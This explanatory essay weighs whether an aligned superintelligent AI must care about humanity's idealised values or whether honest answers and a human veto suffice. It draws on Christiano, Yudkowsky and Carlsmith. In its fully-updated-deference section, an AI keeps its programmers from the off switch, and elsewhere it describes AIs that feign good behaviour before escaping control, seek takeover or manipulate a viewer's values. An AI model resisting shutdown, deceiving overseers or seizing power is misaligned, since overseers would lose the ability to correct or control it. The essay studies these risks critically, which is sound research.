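# Must an aligned superintelligent AI care about humanity's idealised values, or are honest answers and a veto enough?

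## What "aligned", "idealised values" and "honest answers" mean

AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to do what the people who build and use them intend. Much of the theory concerns superintelligent AI, which would far outdo any human expert at nearly every cognitive task. It could carry out plans that no person can understand, and researchers disagree about what would make that safe. One view is that the AI must care about what humanity would want after ideal reflection. The opposing view comes mainly from Paul Christiano and the Alignment Research Center, which he founded. On this view, honest answers to ordinary questions may be enough, provided that people can stop the AI when they dislike the answers.

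*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a scenario in which AIs are building a complicated factory in Tanzania. People understand too little about it to tell whether it will make tiny drones that try to kill everyone and then rewrite the world's data centres to record the highest possible reward for the AIs. Nobody Christiano, Cotra and Xu had spoken to was content with either trusting the AIs to mean well or fighting a permanent arms race against them. The optimists they knew expected either that getting an AI to tell what it knows would turn out to be easy, or that weaker AIs, whose work people can still check, would help humanity reach a more stable position first.

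Suppose neither escape is available yet and the factory is half built. What would make it safe to let the AI finish?

An AI could be safe because it shares humanity's idealised values, meaning what people would want if they knew more, had thought longer and reasoned better. Such an AI will not build a drone factory, so nobody needs to understand the blueprints. The requirement is the claim that a superintelligent AI is aligned only if it cares about these values for their own sake, not as a means to something else. Alternatively, the AI could truthfully tell people what the factory will do, and they could halt the work if they don't like the answer. The planner, meaning the AI or part of an AI that proposes actions, may then have imperfect motives. Safety comes from the honest answers and from a gate, a rule that allows or blocks each action according to those answers. The sufficiency argument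 is that honest answers and a gate can replace concern for idealised values.

### Idealised values and coherent extrapolated volition

The best-known account of idealised values is *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. It begins with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is inside. The diamond is actually in box B. Giving Fred box A would follow his request but wouldn't help him, since he would have chosen box B if he had known where the diamond was. Yudkowsky uses "volition" for what Fred wants in this fuller sense, and "extrapolation" for working it out from the actual Fred.

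Missing facts are the simplest case. Yudkowsky's Fred also decides to murder Steve, and explains that Steve hurts people and has to be stopped. But Fred actually hates Steve, and believes that hatred never justifies killing. If he hated less, he would look back on the plan in horror, so Yudkowsky leaves the murder out of Fred's volition. He describes our volition as what we would wish "if we knew more, thought faster", were closer to the people we would like to be, and had grown up together instead of alone.

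The further the extrapolation runs, the less the present person may recognise the result. Yudkowsky calls this "distance". At a short distance, Fred would agree as soon as somebody explained the wish to him. At a medium distance, he would agree only after long education and argument. At a long distance, he would find his own extrapolated wish incomprehensible. This matters for the factory because an AI acting on very distant wishes might build something for reasons no living person could understand, and the builders could not distinguish it from an AI that had gone wrong.

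Yudkowsky calls extrapolated volitions coherent when many of them are clear and predictable on a matter and strongly agree about it, with no strong disagreement from others. This differs from a majority vote, because a weak and confused preference among 60 per cent of humanity might lose to a strong and clear one among 10 per cent. Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is his proposal that an AI act on the idealised values of humanity as a whole where they agree, and leave a matter alone where they don't. For example, the AI should prevent people's destruction, which nearly everyone would want, but hardly anyone needs it to decide which pizza toppings people eat.

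In Yudkowsky's CEV proposal, preventing a narrow range of bad futures should take less agreement than steering humanity into a particular good one, a detail that summaries tend to omit. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that our very distant future selves would prize cheesecake for reasons we cannot follow. He thought this a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake but probably a good reason to stop anyone destroying the cheesecakes that exist. If the extrapolation became too chaotic, the young AI was to leave the problem pending and call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down in a controlled way, rather than guess. So even the original CEV proposal relied partly on something like a veto, though one that belonged mostly to extrapolated people rather than actual ones.

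### Wanting, predicting and ignoring

An AI can want humanity's idealised values to be fulfilled, it can predict what they are, or it can work without modelling them at all. These are easy to confuse, but the requirement that an aligned AI care about idealised values concerns only the first.

The builders of a CEV system would give it the job of finding out what people would wish on reflection, so it could be committed to those wishes long before it had worked out what they were. An AI could also understand people's values without caring about them. Christiano and colleagues imagine a brilliant marketer who cares only about paperclips and carefully picks a ten-second advertisement. Five years later the viewer decides, apparently by honest reflection, to devote himself to making paperclips. The marketer needs an excellent model of how the viewer's values develop in order to choose that advertisement,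 but has no concern for those values. A superintelligent AI will probably have this sort of predictive skill whether or not anybody trains it to care, so a perfect understanding of our values would be little evidence that it cares about them.

The sufficiency argument tends to favour the AI that leaves these values alone. On Christiano and colleagues' account, the AI needs to understand almost nothing about what future people will want. It keeps people safe, gathers flexible influence on their behalf, and uses that influence once they have made up their minds. It does need basic reasoning about human wants, enough to see, for instance, that future people will be unhappy if they find themselves without power. But it can know that drones would kill people, and say so, without any theory of what those people would value after a thousand years of thought.

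### Honest answers and true answers

An honest answer reports what the system believes, whether or not a human would believe it. It can still be false, because the system may be mistaken, and a dishonest answer may happen to be true.

Suppose the planner expects the factory to make fertiliser and tells people so, but has overlooked a fault that will release poison gas. Its answer is honest but false. Now suppose inspectors ask about a plain, empty warehouse, and the AI answers by working out what the inspectors themselves would conclude. The answer is true because the inspectors would be right, but the AI has not reported its own picture of the warehouse. A question-answerer that works this way is a human simulator. Christiano and colleagues contrast it with a direct translator, which puts the AI's own picture of the world into human terms. The two give identical answers wherever people can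 see what is going on. They differ when the inspectors are mistaken, as at the factory, because the human simulator would repeat the mistake.

Christiano and colleagues have no formal definition of what it means for a machine to "take something to be so". Their working standard is that an AI fails when it gives an answer that it unambiguously knows to be worse than another it could have given. They also list informal signs that an AI knows the answer to a question: the question concerns something real with observable effects, the AI understands how people use the words in it, some feature of the AI's internal computation tracks the fact, and this helps the AI do its main job. If the AI chooses motors and schedules deliveries in ways that make sense for a drone plant but not for a fertiliser plant, then by this standard it knows about the drones, even if it tells the inspectors otherwise.

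A sincere answer can still be false, and a false answer can get people killed. There is still reason to ask only for honesty, because no training method can guarantee true answers on every subject, while honesty rules out plans that succeed only if people don't know about them. If an AI honestly says it doesn't expect a factory to produce drones, it isn't building the factory in order to get drones. Accidents remain possible, as they do with human engineers. This reasoning holds only if the part of the system that answers has access to whatever the planning part knows.

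### Task AI and sovereign AI

How much of this anyone should demand depends on the AI's job. *Task-directed AGI*, an entry on Arbital, a wiki that holds much of Yudkowsky's later writing, describes a task AI as one that follows a series of human orders, each of which it can complete with limited effort and resources. It can ask its user questions before and during the work. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls such a system a genie and contrasts it with a sovereign, which pursues long-term goals in the world, acting on its own values without needing permission. In *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI*, Yudkowsky (2016) gives a model problem for task AIs, which is to build one that can paint all cars pink without filling the whole future with pink cars. In Tanzania, a task AI would be building the factory because somebody ordered, say, a vaccine plant of a certain size, while a sovereign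 would be building it because it had concluded that the world should contain one.

Yudkowsky meant CEV for sovereigns, which are superintelligences that act autonomously. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* presents it as the ideal goal for such an AI, but only if the builders are extremely confident that they can align an AI on a very complicated target. The entry calls CEV far too hard for a first attempt. According to the entry, the first AI should probably be a task AI that performs some fairly simple act to get humanity out of immediate danger, and people could agree in advance to try CEV next. Requiring every kind of superintelligent AI to care about humanity's idealised values therefore goes further than Yudkowsky does. A defender of the requirement could reply that a superintelligent system will not stay a task AI for long, but that claim needs its own argument.

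The AI that Christiano and colleagues have in mind gathers influence over long periods and keeps options open, as a sovereign might, but it leaves people to decide how to use that influence. It therefore does not fit neatly into either category. It would also have to be at least somewhat corrigible, that is, disposed to let people correct it, retrain it or shut it down, because a veto is of little use if the AI gets around it.

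### A weak and a strong sense of "aligned"

Much of the disagreement over the requirement depends on what "aligned" means. In a weak sense, an AI is aligned if it does not take over and people get the main benefits of having it. In a strong sense, it is aligned only if the long-run future goes as well as it could.

The weak sense is close to the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's definition in *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* His two goals are safety, meaning that rogue AIs do not become the dominant actors on the planet, and access to the main benefits of superintelligence. An AI goes rogue when it seeks power in ways that neither its designers nor its users intended, for example by resisting shutdown, misrepresenting facts that bear on safety or manipulating its own training. Somebody solves the problem, in his sense, if they build superintelligent agents, become able to draw out their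 main useful abilities safely, and achieve both goals. Carlsmith deliberately leaves open what the agents want.

Carlsmith's standard is modest, and it counts access to a benefit even if nobody uses it. A world that could cure cancer with its AI but chooses not to still passes, as does one in which a totalitarian regime puts obedient superintelligent AI mainly to bad uses. Carlsmith sets aside several stricter standards, including safety that lasts forever and safety for the most powerful AI it is possible to build. He also sets aside what he calls complete alignment, in which AIs fully share the values people would endorse in the limit of reflection. He doesn't think the main benefits depend on it.

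Under the weak sense, the requirement becomes very hard to defend, because it means that no superintelligent AI could refrain from taking over while doing useful work unless it had intrinsic concern for humanity's idealised values. A single possible counterexample would refute that. One candidate is an AI that builds the vaccine plant, answers questions about it honestly and stops when told to. A defender has to show that such an AI could not exist or could not stay that way. The usual argument is that only concern for those values could contain a superintelligence's pursuit of its goals, but Carlsmith accepts hardly any of the argument's steps. He thinks that limits on an AI's options can help, that an AI can have firm rules such as a rule against lying, and that people should keep the ability to correct it.

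The requirement is more plausible in the strong sense. If idealised values are the measure of how well the future goes, whatever steers the future should follow them. Carlsmith concedes that an AI that is to optimise the world without limits and never accept correction needs to share those values, almost by definition. Even so, the requirement does not quite follow, because an AI has to care about those values only if it does the steering. People could steer instead, with AIs that inform and protect them, and reach a very good future through their own reflection.

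### The premises of the sufficiency argument

Christiano and colleagues offer their version as a sketch of why honest answers may be enough, and they are open about its gaps. It comes down to five premises:

1. People can get honest answers from a superhuman AI, including answers that nobody is able to check.
2. Ordinary questions, such as whether people are alive and whether anyone has tampered with the cameras, are enough to tell acceptable actions from dangerous ones.
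3. The gate works, so that acting on the answers stops harmful plans in time and lets useful ones through.
4. People who stay safe will go on to settle their values in an acceptable way.
5. A system under these constraints can compete with unaligned AI that has none.

Which premises the argument needs depends on the sense of "aligned". The weak sense doesn't need the fourth, since avoiding a takeover and having access to a cure for cancer don't depend on what people conclude about ethics a century later. Under the strong sense, the argument depends mostly on the fourth, because people who are safe but reflect badly could still waste the future. Both senses need the fifth, because honest AI protects nobody if a faster and less scrupulous rival takes over first.

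All five have to hold for the argument to work, but if one clearly failed, that would not show that an aligned superintelligent AI must care about humanity's idealised values. Carlsmith points out that people might get most of the benefits with narrower AIs, or with systems only somewhat more capable than humans, and never build superintelligent agents. They might also give up some of the benefits to stay safe. Someone who thinks no AI will ever answer honestly about the factory could conclude that builders should give AIs humanity's idealised values, or that nobody should let AIs build factories.

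## Why a superintelligent agent is thought to need humanity's idealised values

Someone who defends the requirement has to explain why a superintelligent AI must care about humanity's idealised values, when decent behaviour and a fair grasp of other people's wishes are enough in a human colleague. The case rests on three premises:

1. When an agent optimises hard for a goal that omits part of what people value, it drives the omitted part to an extreme.
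2. The kindness an AI learns in training may not tell it how to choose between whole futures, so it needs a goal that does, such as CEV.
3. An AI that reflects on its commitments may drop any that aren't its own values.

If all three hold, an AI with roughly good values, or with other goals constrained by firm rules, is safe only until it is powerful enough to determine the future by itself.

### Premise 1: hard optimisation ruins what the goal leaves out

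Suppose an AI runs a vaccine plant, and its only goal is to make as many doses as possible. People want the doses, but they also want the river beside the plant to stay clean. If the AI has only ordinary options, pursuing its goal usually keeps the river clean too, because a well-run plant makes more doses and spills less. A superintelligent AI would have far more options, and the plan that yields the most doses might use up the whole river to cool machinery.

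Not every flawed goal has this effect. Suppose an AI divides 100 units of resources between doses and the river, and the true value to people is the square root of the product of the two amounts, so they want some of each. An even split is worth 50. An AI that counts only doses will spend all 100 units on them, which is worth nothing. An AI that values both, with the same diminishing returns as people, but gives doses 60 per cent of the weight will split the resources 60 to 40. That is worth about 49, a loss of only 2 per cent. But if its goal simply adds up the two amounts with those weights, without diminishing returns, it will again put everything into doses. The size of the loss therefore depends heavily on the mathematical form of the goal, and Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, writes that he has yet to see a rigorous version of the general argument.

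Another version of the argument doesn't depend on leaving the river out. The AI may have a concept of a clean river that matches ours in every familiar case but differs slightly elsewhere. If it searches a vastly larger set of possibilities for the highest score, it may find something that nobody would call a river. Carlsmith calls this "extremal Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being reliable once people aim at it. The AI's standard and the true one are correlated among ordinary options but not far outside them, so the outcome the AI ranks highest may be no better for people than one picked at random. Yudkowsky now puts more weight on this version. In a comment that Carlsmith quotes, he expects goals that look roughly right in training but reach their maximum somewhere very different, rather than a near miss in which an AI cares about love and happiness but not music.

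Carlsmith accepts, for the sake of argument, that extreme optimisation of slightly wrong long-term goals would leave a nearly worthless world, but he has doubts. The same reasoning seems to imply that small differences in values between two people, or between one person's younger and older selves, would be ruinous if either optimised hard enough. Some value systems also look less fragile, such as those focused mainly on preventing suffering, or those that include concern for how things go by other people's standards.

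His best reply is that an AI can use a concept without maximising it. It is fairly easy to train an image classifier to recognise cats in unfamiliar photographs, even if its concept of a cat differs from ours in odd cases. Producing the most catlike image possible requires a far more accurate concept. Similarly, an AI that discards every plan that would poison the river only needs to recognise poisoning when it comes up. The first premise is therefore a good reason not to build a maximiser with a flawed goal, but a much weaker reason to demand a perfect goal of an AI that doesn't maximise one.

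### Premise 2: learned kindness may not rank whole futures

Trainers reward particular actions. The plant's AI, for example, might earn approval for explaining a fault clearly or admitting that a repair had failed. "Helpful" describes such actions quite well, but it gives little guidance to an agent that steers the long-run future and has to compare entire histories of the universe. That agent might interpret "help the engineers" as keeping them alive and in charge, or as reshaping their minds until they want only things it can easily supply. Both interpretations are consistent with its training, because neither choice ever came up in the plant.

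Defenders of the premise therefore look for a goal that does rank whole futures, and they arrive at coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) by fixing the faults in simpler goals. A written list of good things would be incomplete. The AI could instead consult its model of a person and do whatever that person wants, but people have urges they regret, and the AI would have a reason to make them easier to please. Counting only the desires a person would endorse with more knowledge and thought removes some of those problems, but there are many ways to imagine a wiser version of somebody, and these versions may disagree. Under CEV, the AI therefore acts only where different extrapolations, and different people, agree.

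An AI built for a particular job can mostly avoid the need for humanity's idealised values. Developers mostly want systems that follow instructions, and "do what this person means" looks far simpler than "work out what humanity would want for the rest of time". People who think a superintelligent agent would need those values often agree that nobody should aim for coherent extrapolated volition yet. Their claim is about an AI whose intelligence can grow without limit, and they hope that systems that just follow instructions will help people with the harder problem before such an AI exists.

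Carlsmith describes how an AI could follow instructions without ranking possible futures. It checks whether each available action follows the instructions and rejects any that don't. It obeys even when doing so will get it shut down and so prevent it from following any later instructions. It can still plan ahead. If engineers tell it to raise a plant's output over ten years, it will make a ten-year plan, but only because following the instruction requires one. Carlsmith compares it to a virtuous person who works tirelessly to save children because virtue demands it.

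Yudkowsky has long argued that powerful agents will come to act as if they were maximising a single consistent utility function, a numerical ranking of outcomes, because agents without one waste resources. Someone who prefers an apple to a pear, a pear to a plum and a plum to an apple will pay a little for each swap, and can end up with the original fruit and less money. If a rule-following AI has a similar defect, competition or its own efforts to improve itself might turn it into an agent that ranks whole futures.

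Carlsmith answers that this confuses consistency at one time with consistency over time. An AI may refuse to tell a lie today even though it will tell five lies tomorrow as a result. Its preferences among today's options need not be circular. It lacks a single ranking that stays fixed from day to day, but the theorems do not mention time. He also thinks that the size of any loss matters, since charm and energy do far more for a person's success than immunity to bets that exploit inconsistent preferences. This is a good answer to the theorems, but there is still practical pressure against such rules. As he concedes, an agent forbidden to break the law will have a harder time making money, and a powerful enough optimiser may find ways around the rule.

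### Premise 3: reflection may undo a commitment

An AI's alignment is reflectively stable if the AI would keep it when given the choice to modify itself. In *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment*, Lucassen, Henry and colleagues (2024) describe how an AI could lose an unstable commitment just by getting better at long tasks. They picture the AI's plans as a stack, which at the plant might have "do what the engineers want" at the top, "raise output" below it and "repair pump three" at the bottom.

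A good planner has to notice when a step is no longer worthwhile. Lucassen and colleagues propose a test for when the AI should step back. Under this test, it should drop its old plan if replanning from some level of the stack, using everything it now knows, would lead it to act differently. This is useful when the pump turns out to be beyond repair, but the danger is that the AI may also re-examine the top of the stack. If it would abandon its commitment to "do what the engineers want" on examination, then the better it gets at stepping back, the sooner it will examine that commitment. Until then, its good behaviour rests on an unexamined belief that obedience serves its deepest goals, and that behaviour may not reveal the problem.

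Lucassen and colleagues looked for both risk factors in OpenAI's language models of the time. In one experiment, they told GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 to solve quadratic equations by trying factoring first, and chose equations on which factoring would fail. The models had to notice this and switch to the quadratic formula. They were also interrupted at intervals and asked whether they needed to change method. GPT-4 became more likely to answer yes shortly before it switched, as the theory predicts for a planner that reconsiders its method at the right time. GPT-3.5-turbo showed no such pattern.

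Another experiment used the card game Dominion. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-turbo chose the card they preferred from every pair in a set of six, and the experimenters checked the choices for circular preferences. GPT-4 had far fewer. When shown one of its circular preferences and offered the chance to remove it, GPT-4, unlike GPT-3.5-turbo, accepted every time under all six wordings of the question.

These results are slight evidence for the premise. Both models are long out of date, and making preferences about cards more consistent is very different from abandoning a commitment to obey people. The models' answers about changing method also varied noticeably with the wording of the question, and the experimenters had to choose a wording arbitrarily. They acknowledge that the card results could mean either that more capable models are approaching stable preferences that still let people correct them,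 or that these models are on their way to losing the inconsistencies that make correction possible.

In later experiments, Stroganov (2026), in *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, let six models rewrite their own system prompts, the standing instructions that come before a conversation. Each model started with an empty prompt, then drafted, tested and adopted new versions until it ended the process itself. Across 54 runs, honesty, clarity and curiosity kept appearing among the values in the prompts, even in a GPT-4o run that the experimenter extended to 101 rounds. These results cover only what the prompts contained, not how the models behaved. The underlying trained model also stayed the same throughout, so it could keep pulling the prompts back towards familiar values.

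*Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (2026) gives some reason for more concern. The experimenters assigned each agent a value, such as openness or conservation, and compared scores on a coding benchmark. When the agents could revise their assigned values at every round, the gaps between their scores shrank roughly threefold. Scores for openness, previously the highest, fell back, and scores for conservation, previously the lowest, improved. The assigned values seem to have lost some of their influence, though scores alone can't show what the agents changed. Together, the two studies hint that values from training may last better than values written into the instructions. That would fit the third premise, but the set-ups differ too much for a firm comparison.

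Even if the premise is true, it doesn't single out idealised values. Concern for those values would also have to survive reflection, and a stable but mistaken version would be worse than an unstable one. Other commitments might last too. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay suggests giving an AI the goal of empowering its principal, the person it works for. The AI would then want to keep that person in control for its own reasons, so reflection need not undo its obedience. An AI that had only a rough version of this goal might change itself to fit the goal better, an idea the commenter credits to Christiano. The commenter is unsure that this would work and warns that training could produce an AI that merely seeks reward. But if it did work, the AI would have a stable intrinsic concern for something other than humanity's idealised values.

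### Yudkowsky and Soares on alien motives

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares turn these general worries into a forecast. As Carlsmith reconstructs their argument, current methods will give AIs a tangle of strange drives that happened to earn reward in training. The world that best satisfies those drives will contain almost nothing that people value. A superintelligent AI could take over and create that world, so anyone who builds superintelligence with anything like current techniques will bring about catastrophe.

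Carlsmith, who was about to join Anthropic and wrote in a personal capacity, doubts the first step but does not dismiss it. Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI training with natural selection, which favoured people who had children but produced people who use contraception. Natural selection could not have made early humans care about genetic fitness directly, because they had no concept of it, whereas language models learn concepts such as honesty from vast amounts of human writing before anyone rewards them for honest behaviour. The misbehaviour Carlsmith knew of in models at the time also seemed to come mostly from recognisable aims, such as finishing a task, though he warned that this could change quickly. He still finds it plausible that the models' underlying motives are strange and will remain so.

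Carlsmith mainly disagrees about what follows if an AI's preferences are strange. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI with a great many preferences is likely to have at least one that is open-ended, meaning that more matter and energy would always satisfy it slightly better. Carlsmith replies that this gives the AI some reason to take over, but that this reason may be outweighed, depending on how content the AI is with its best permitted option, how strongly it objects to the means of taking over, and how much it fears the results of a failed attempt. One open-ended preference is enough to make the AI take over only if it has almost no reason not to, and he sees no reason to assume that for AIs of intermediate ability.

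Carlsmith also imagines two AIs that differ only in that one is motivated by honesty and the other by "schmonesty", a slightly different concept that leads to the same behaviour in training. If honesty keeps the first AI safe, the second may turn down the same dangerous opportunities, just as two honest people can disagree about far-fetched cases and still both refuse to commit fraud. Schmonesty would be disastrous only if it differed from honesty in exactly the situations where the AI could seize power. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that slightly wrong goals lead to worthless outcomes, but Carlsmith has seen no comparable argument that slightly wrong rules of conduct lead to takeovers.

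Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligent AI to constantly face situations radically unlike its training, because it is more intelligent and has more options. Carlsmith thinks developers might avoid such a sharp change. They could increase an AI's abilities only while it has no chance of seizing power, then test it at its new level before giving it important work. They could also keep training it on a random sample of its real tasks, so that dangerous situations would look just like the ones it was trained on.

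This helps less if the AI behaves well to gain trust. Another commenter points out that an AI that cares only about reward will work well while it cannot escape control, and that nobody should be surprised if it escapes as soon as it can. Carlsmith is also very worried about such deception.

Rules of conduct also have a problem that Carlsmith calls the "nearest unblocked neighbor". If an AI refuses to lie but has many ways of taking over, it may choose one that involves no lies. The AI may also give a rule so little weight that its other goals override it, or so much that it becomes obsessed with avoiding the slightest chance of breaking it. It might also build a second AI without the rule. Carlsmith concludes that relying on strange motives to keep smarter-than-human AIs in check seems "extremely dangerous", although he is more hopeful than Yudkowsky and Soares that it could work. He has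 found a gap in their argument, but his replies don't show that anyone can build a corrigible superintelligence.

### The arguments concern an agent without a check

These arguments are strongest for a sovereign, meaning an AI whose actions nothing outside it limits. The first premise matters most if the AI can search for its favourite outcome and then bring it about. The second assumes that the AI has to choose between whole futures, and the third is disastrous only if people cannot intervene after the AI changes its mind.

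Carlsmith concludes that even a sovereign AI with exactly the right long-term values would have reason to take over if it could do so easily, because it would be unlikely to expect flawed and quarrelling humans to produce an equally good future on their own. People might like the result, but they would still have lost control. He doubts that even a perfectly benevolent AI dictator would clearly be ideal.

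In a 2022 passage that Carlsmith quotes, Yudkowsky treats a sovereign built on CEV and a corrigible AI, "which doesn't want exactly what we want", as separate approaches, and regards both as unsolvable, for different reasons. Carlsmith understands Yudkowsky and Soares to think that a corrigible AI is the better goal for the near future, but to expect the attempt to fail. Their pessimism about corrigibility is therefore separate from any claim that "aligned" has to mean sharing humanity's idealised values.

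This fits Yudkowsky's older advice that the first advanced AI should be a task AI. Arbital's entry on CEV gives three reasons against starting with CEV. An autonomous, open-ended mission is harder to make safe than a limited task. CEV is also an odd goal because it involves recursion. Finally, even phrases such as "know more" are complicated and depend on value judgements, so a team might first have to build an AI that understands these phrases and then tell it to carry out CEV. In that case, people would need an AI that is good at following instructions before they could have one that acts on humanity's idealised values.

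### Fully updated deference

Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* explains why an AI that cares about people's values may still not let people correct it. The hope is that it would welcome correction because it knows that it may have misunderstood those values and that people know them better.

Suppose an AI is developing a valley and wants to turn it into whatever people would truly value there. It thinks this is farmland, forest or housing, with a one-third chance of each. It starts on farmland, then sees its programmers walking towards the off switch. It believes that they know the right answer and would not stop it if farmland were correct, so it rules farmland out and now considers forest and housing equally likely. The table gives illustrative scores for its options, where 100 is the best the AI could achieve if it knew the answer.

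| What the AI does next | If forest is right | If housing is right | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carries on with farmland | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Plants forest everywhere | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| Builds housing everywhere | 0 | 100 | 50 |
| Makes the best compromise | 55 | 55 | 55 |
| Shuts down and leaves the work to people | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Avoids shutdown, learns the answer, then acts | 95 | 95 | 95 |

Without the last row, the AI shuts down. People are less capable than it is, and score only 70, but they will work on the right project, while the AI would have to compromise. In general, let *F* and *H* be the scores for forest and housing, *c* the AI's best compromise, and *f* and *h* what people would achieve in each case. The AI prefers to shut down whenever

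½*F*(*c*) + ½*H*(*c*) < ½*F*(*f*) + ½*H*(*h*).

The last row changes the AI's choice. The AI can keep people away from the switch, study them until it knows which project they want, and then do the work better than they could. It can remove the uncertainty that made it willing to stop, so it no longer has a reason to defer.

Even before it has learned anything, an AI has a reason to avoid shutdown if it can foresee that it will eventually know enough to act alone. According to Arbital, if people can predict that the AI will want to run things by itself once it has seen all the evidence, a sufficiently intelligent AI can predict this too, and will behave much as if it had already seen that evidence.

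One attempted fix is to make the AI believe that it can never learn the right answer by watching people. But the AI was willing to shut down only because it thought that people's behaviour reflects the right answer. If it does, the AI can learn the answer from what they do, and if it doesn't, the AI has no reason to defer to them. If the AI becomes convinced that no further evidence will help, it will average over the remaining possibilities and pursue the average as a fixed goal. A more speculative idea in Arbital is to build an AI that believes its own reasoning about its goals will go wrong however much it learns, but nobody there has worked out how.

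Supporters of the approach can reply that the AI in the table is right to resist, because if it really will learn what people want, switching it off only makes things worse. The reply works if the correct answer was among the possibilities the AI considered and its way of learning would lead it there. But people want an off switch partly because they aren't sure of that. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) gives the example of an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour but isn't sure which colour that is. Its questions would be sincere, and the answers could settle the colour, but they would never lead it to consider that people don't want the paperclips.

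Arbital notes that a difference in goals may not cause conflict if the AI would lose more by fighting than it could gain, or if it has the limited preferences of a task AI. An AI whose only goal is to finish one valley, and which has no use for more resources afterwards, has much less reason to stop people from switching it off. For an AI with open-ended aims, though, concern for people's values and willingness to accept correction are separate properties, so builders who want both have to provide each one.

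### A wrongly specified CEV

This makes mistakes in the definition of CEV especially dangerous. Thomas Cederborg, a critic of the proposal, found one in a method that Yudkowsky had considered for combining people's wishes. The method comes from Bostrom's "parliamentary model", in which representatives of different moral theories bargain over decisions and can use their influence on the decisions they care about most. Arbital's entry on CEV says this protects minorities with strong views, such as people who oppose cruelty to animals.

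Bargaining needs a default outcome in case nobody reaches a deal. In Bostrom's original version, a randomly chosen person becomes dictator. Suppose that 1 per cent of people truly want everyone else to live in hell, that the rest would choose heaven for all, and that hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. Without a deal, an ordinary person's expected value is 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01, slightly worse than getting nothing. The 1 per cent can therefore demand the entire future in return for not hurting anyone, and everybody else should accept.

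In a 2023 note in Arbital's entry, Yudkowsky accepted Cederborg's point as more than enough reason to reject that starting point. He added that anyone who couldn't reliably spot such a flaw, possibly including himself, wasn't reliably smart enough to implement CEV, and that it probably wasn't a good idea for people of present-day intelligence to try. Even an AI that cared completely and intrinsically about this version of CEV would give the future to the 1 per cent, and by the reasoning about the valley it might resist anyone who tried to correct it.

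Another danger is that most people might be selfish even after ideal reflection. In Arbital's example, 90 per cent of extrapolated humanity would happily create artificial people and mistreat them. Arbital's remedy is to extrapolate the project's contributors separately and let their idealised selves accept or reject humanity's result as a whole. If they reject it, the AI starts again without the parts of people's extrapolated wishes that would ignore everyone else if they had the power. If they reject that too, the AI shuts down.

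The builders could also look at the result before letting the AI act on it, but they might be tempted to replace it with something they like better. Arbital gives the example of ancient Greeks who build such a machine, look at the future it has chosen, and are horrified to find no glorious deaths in battle. If the builders don't look, a programming mistake could destroy everything. The suggested compromise is to let one person see the result and answer only "proceed" or "stop". That person would need a truthful picture of what the AI was about to do to judge well, so even this plan for a sovereign AI would depend on honest information and a veto.

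## Putting idealised values into the question instead of the goal

An AI can act on people's idealised values without caring about them. Suppose the builders of a vaccine plant have a machine that only answers questions and a simple program that acts on the answers. Before each decision, the program asks the machine which option the builders would choose if they could think it over for a thousand years, then takes the option given in the answer. Idealised values determine everything the program does, but they appear only in its question, and neither the program nor the machine needs to have the goal of fulfilling them.

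Christiano develops this idea in Arbital's *Safe AI from question-answering*, which asks whether a box that answers yes or no would be enough to build an efficient autonomous agent aligned with human values. This agent is closer to a sovereign than to a task AI, because no living person approves its decisions.

### The box and what the system asks it

Christiano assumes that the box never gives an answer predictably worse than some reference human would give, meaning that nobody can describe a set of questions on which they would expect the human to guess right more often. He also assumes that the box's language is at least as expressive as mathematical notation. A box that understood English would make everything easier, but he wants the design to work even with the least convenient box of this kind, which takes a mathematical statement and returns the probability that it is true.

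The assumption about the reference human covers honesty as well as skill. If the box lied whenever somebody asked about its shutdown, the human would do better on those questions, which the assumption rules out. Lies that nobody could predict are harder to rule out, because the assumption concerns only what people can predict. Whether anyone can train a superhuman system to be honest is a separate problem.

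At each decision, the system asks which of two actions the user would think best if they "considered my situation at great length". It then takes the likelier answer. Two options are enough, since any longer plan or message can be spelled out in binary. A box that understands only mathematics has no idea who the user is, however, so the builders have to define the question formally, in three steps:

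1. They define the user as a mapping from inputs to responses. They supply concrete examples of the user's behaviour and a rule for learning a model from them. The rule is no use for finding the model efficiently, but it does pick out a definite one.
2. They define a simple interactive setting in which this modelled user can deliberate. The user might grow more intelligent there, found new sciences, simulate an entire civilisation or trace the consequences of each option in detail.
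3. They read off the choice. The user eventually outputs 0 or 1, and the box estimates the probability of each.

Nobody runs this process. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem*, a blog post about an earlier version of the idea, compares such definitions to that of the number of primes below 2^(2^100), which is easy to define but hard to compute exactly. Mathematicians can estimate that number closely without listing the primes. Similarly, the box might confidently predict that the user would still object to poisoning a river after a thousand years of thought, without following any of those thoughts.

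The question is about actions rather than whole futures, a choice Christiano defends in Arbital's *Indirect decision theory*. He defines *U′*(*a*) as how good the user would judge action *a* to be after ideal reflection. The more familiar approach defines *U*(*w*) as how good the user would judge world *w* to be after the same reflection, and the AI picks the action with the highest expected *U*. The builders then have to decide how likely each world is and what exactly it means for a world to result from an action. With *U′*, these decisions are left to the imagined user, along with the value judgment.

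The imagined user then has to understand what each action would lead to. Christiano doesn't think this is a demanding requirement, because the user needs to be only as wise as the AI. If the AI can't foresee that people would like some distant result, it can't choose an action for the sake of that result anyway. He is less sure that a superintelligent AI will work by scoring individual actions. Maximising the value of worlds might be the principle that organises such a system, and scoring actions might not be an adequate substitute.

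### The theorem and its proof

To prove something about this design, Christiano simplifies the third step. After deliberating, the user gives each possible outcome a utility between 0 and 1, which can be called its considered utility. The user then chooses between the two actions at random, with probabilities that differ by exactly as much as the utilities do. If action 1 would lead to utility *u*₁ and action 0 to *u*₀, then

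P(1) − P(0) = *u*₁ − *u*₀.

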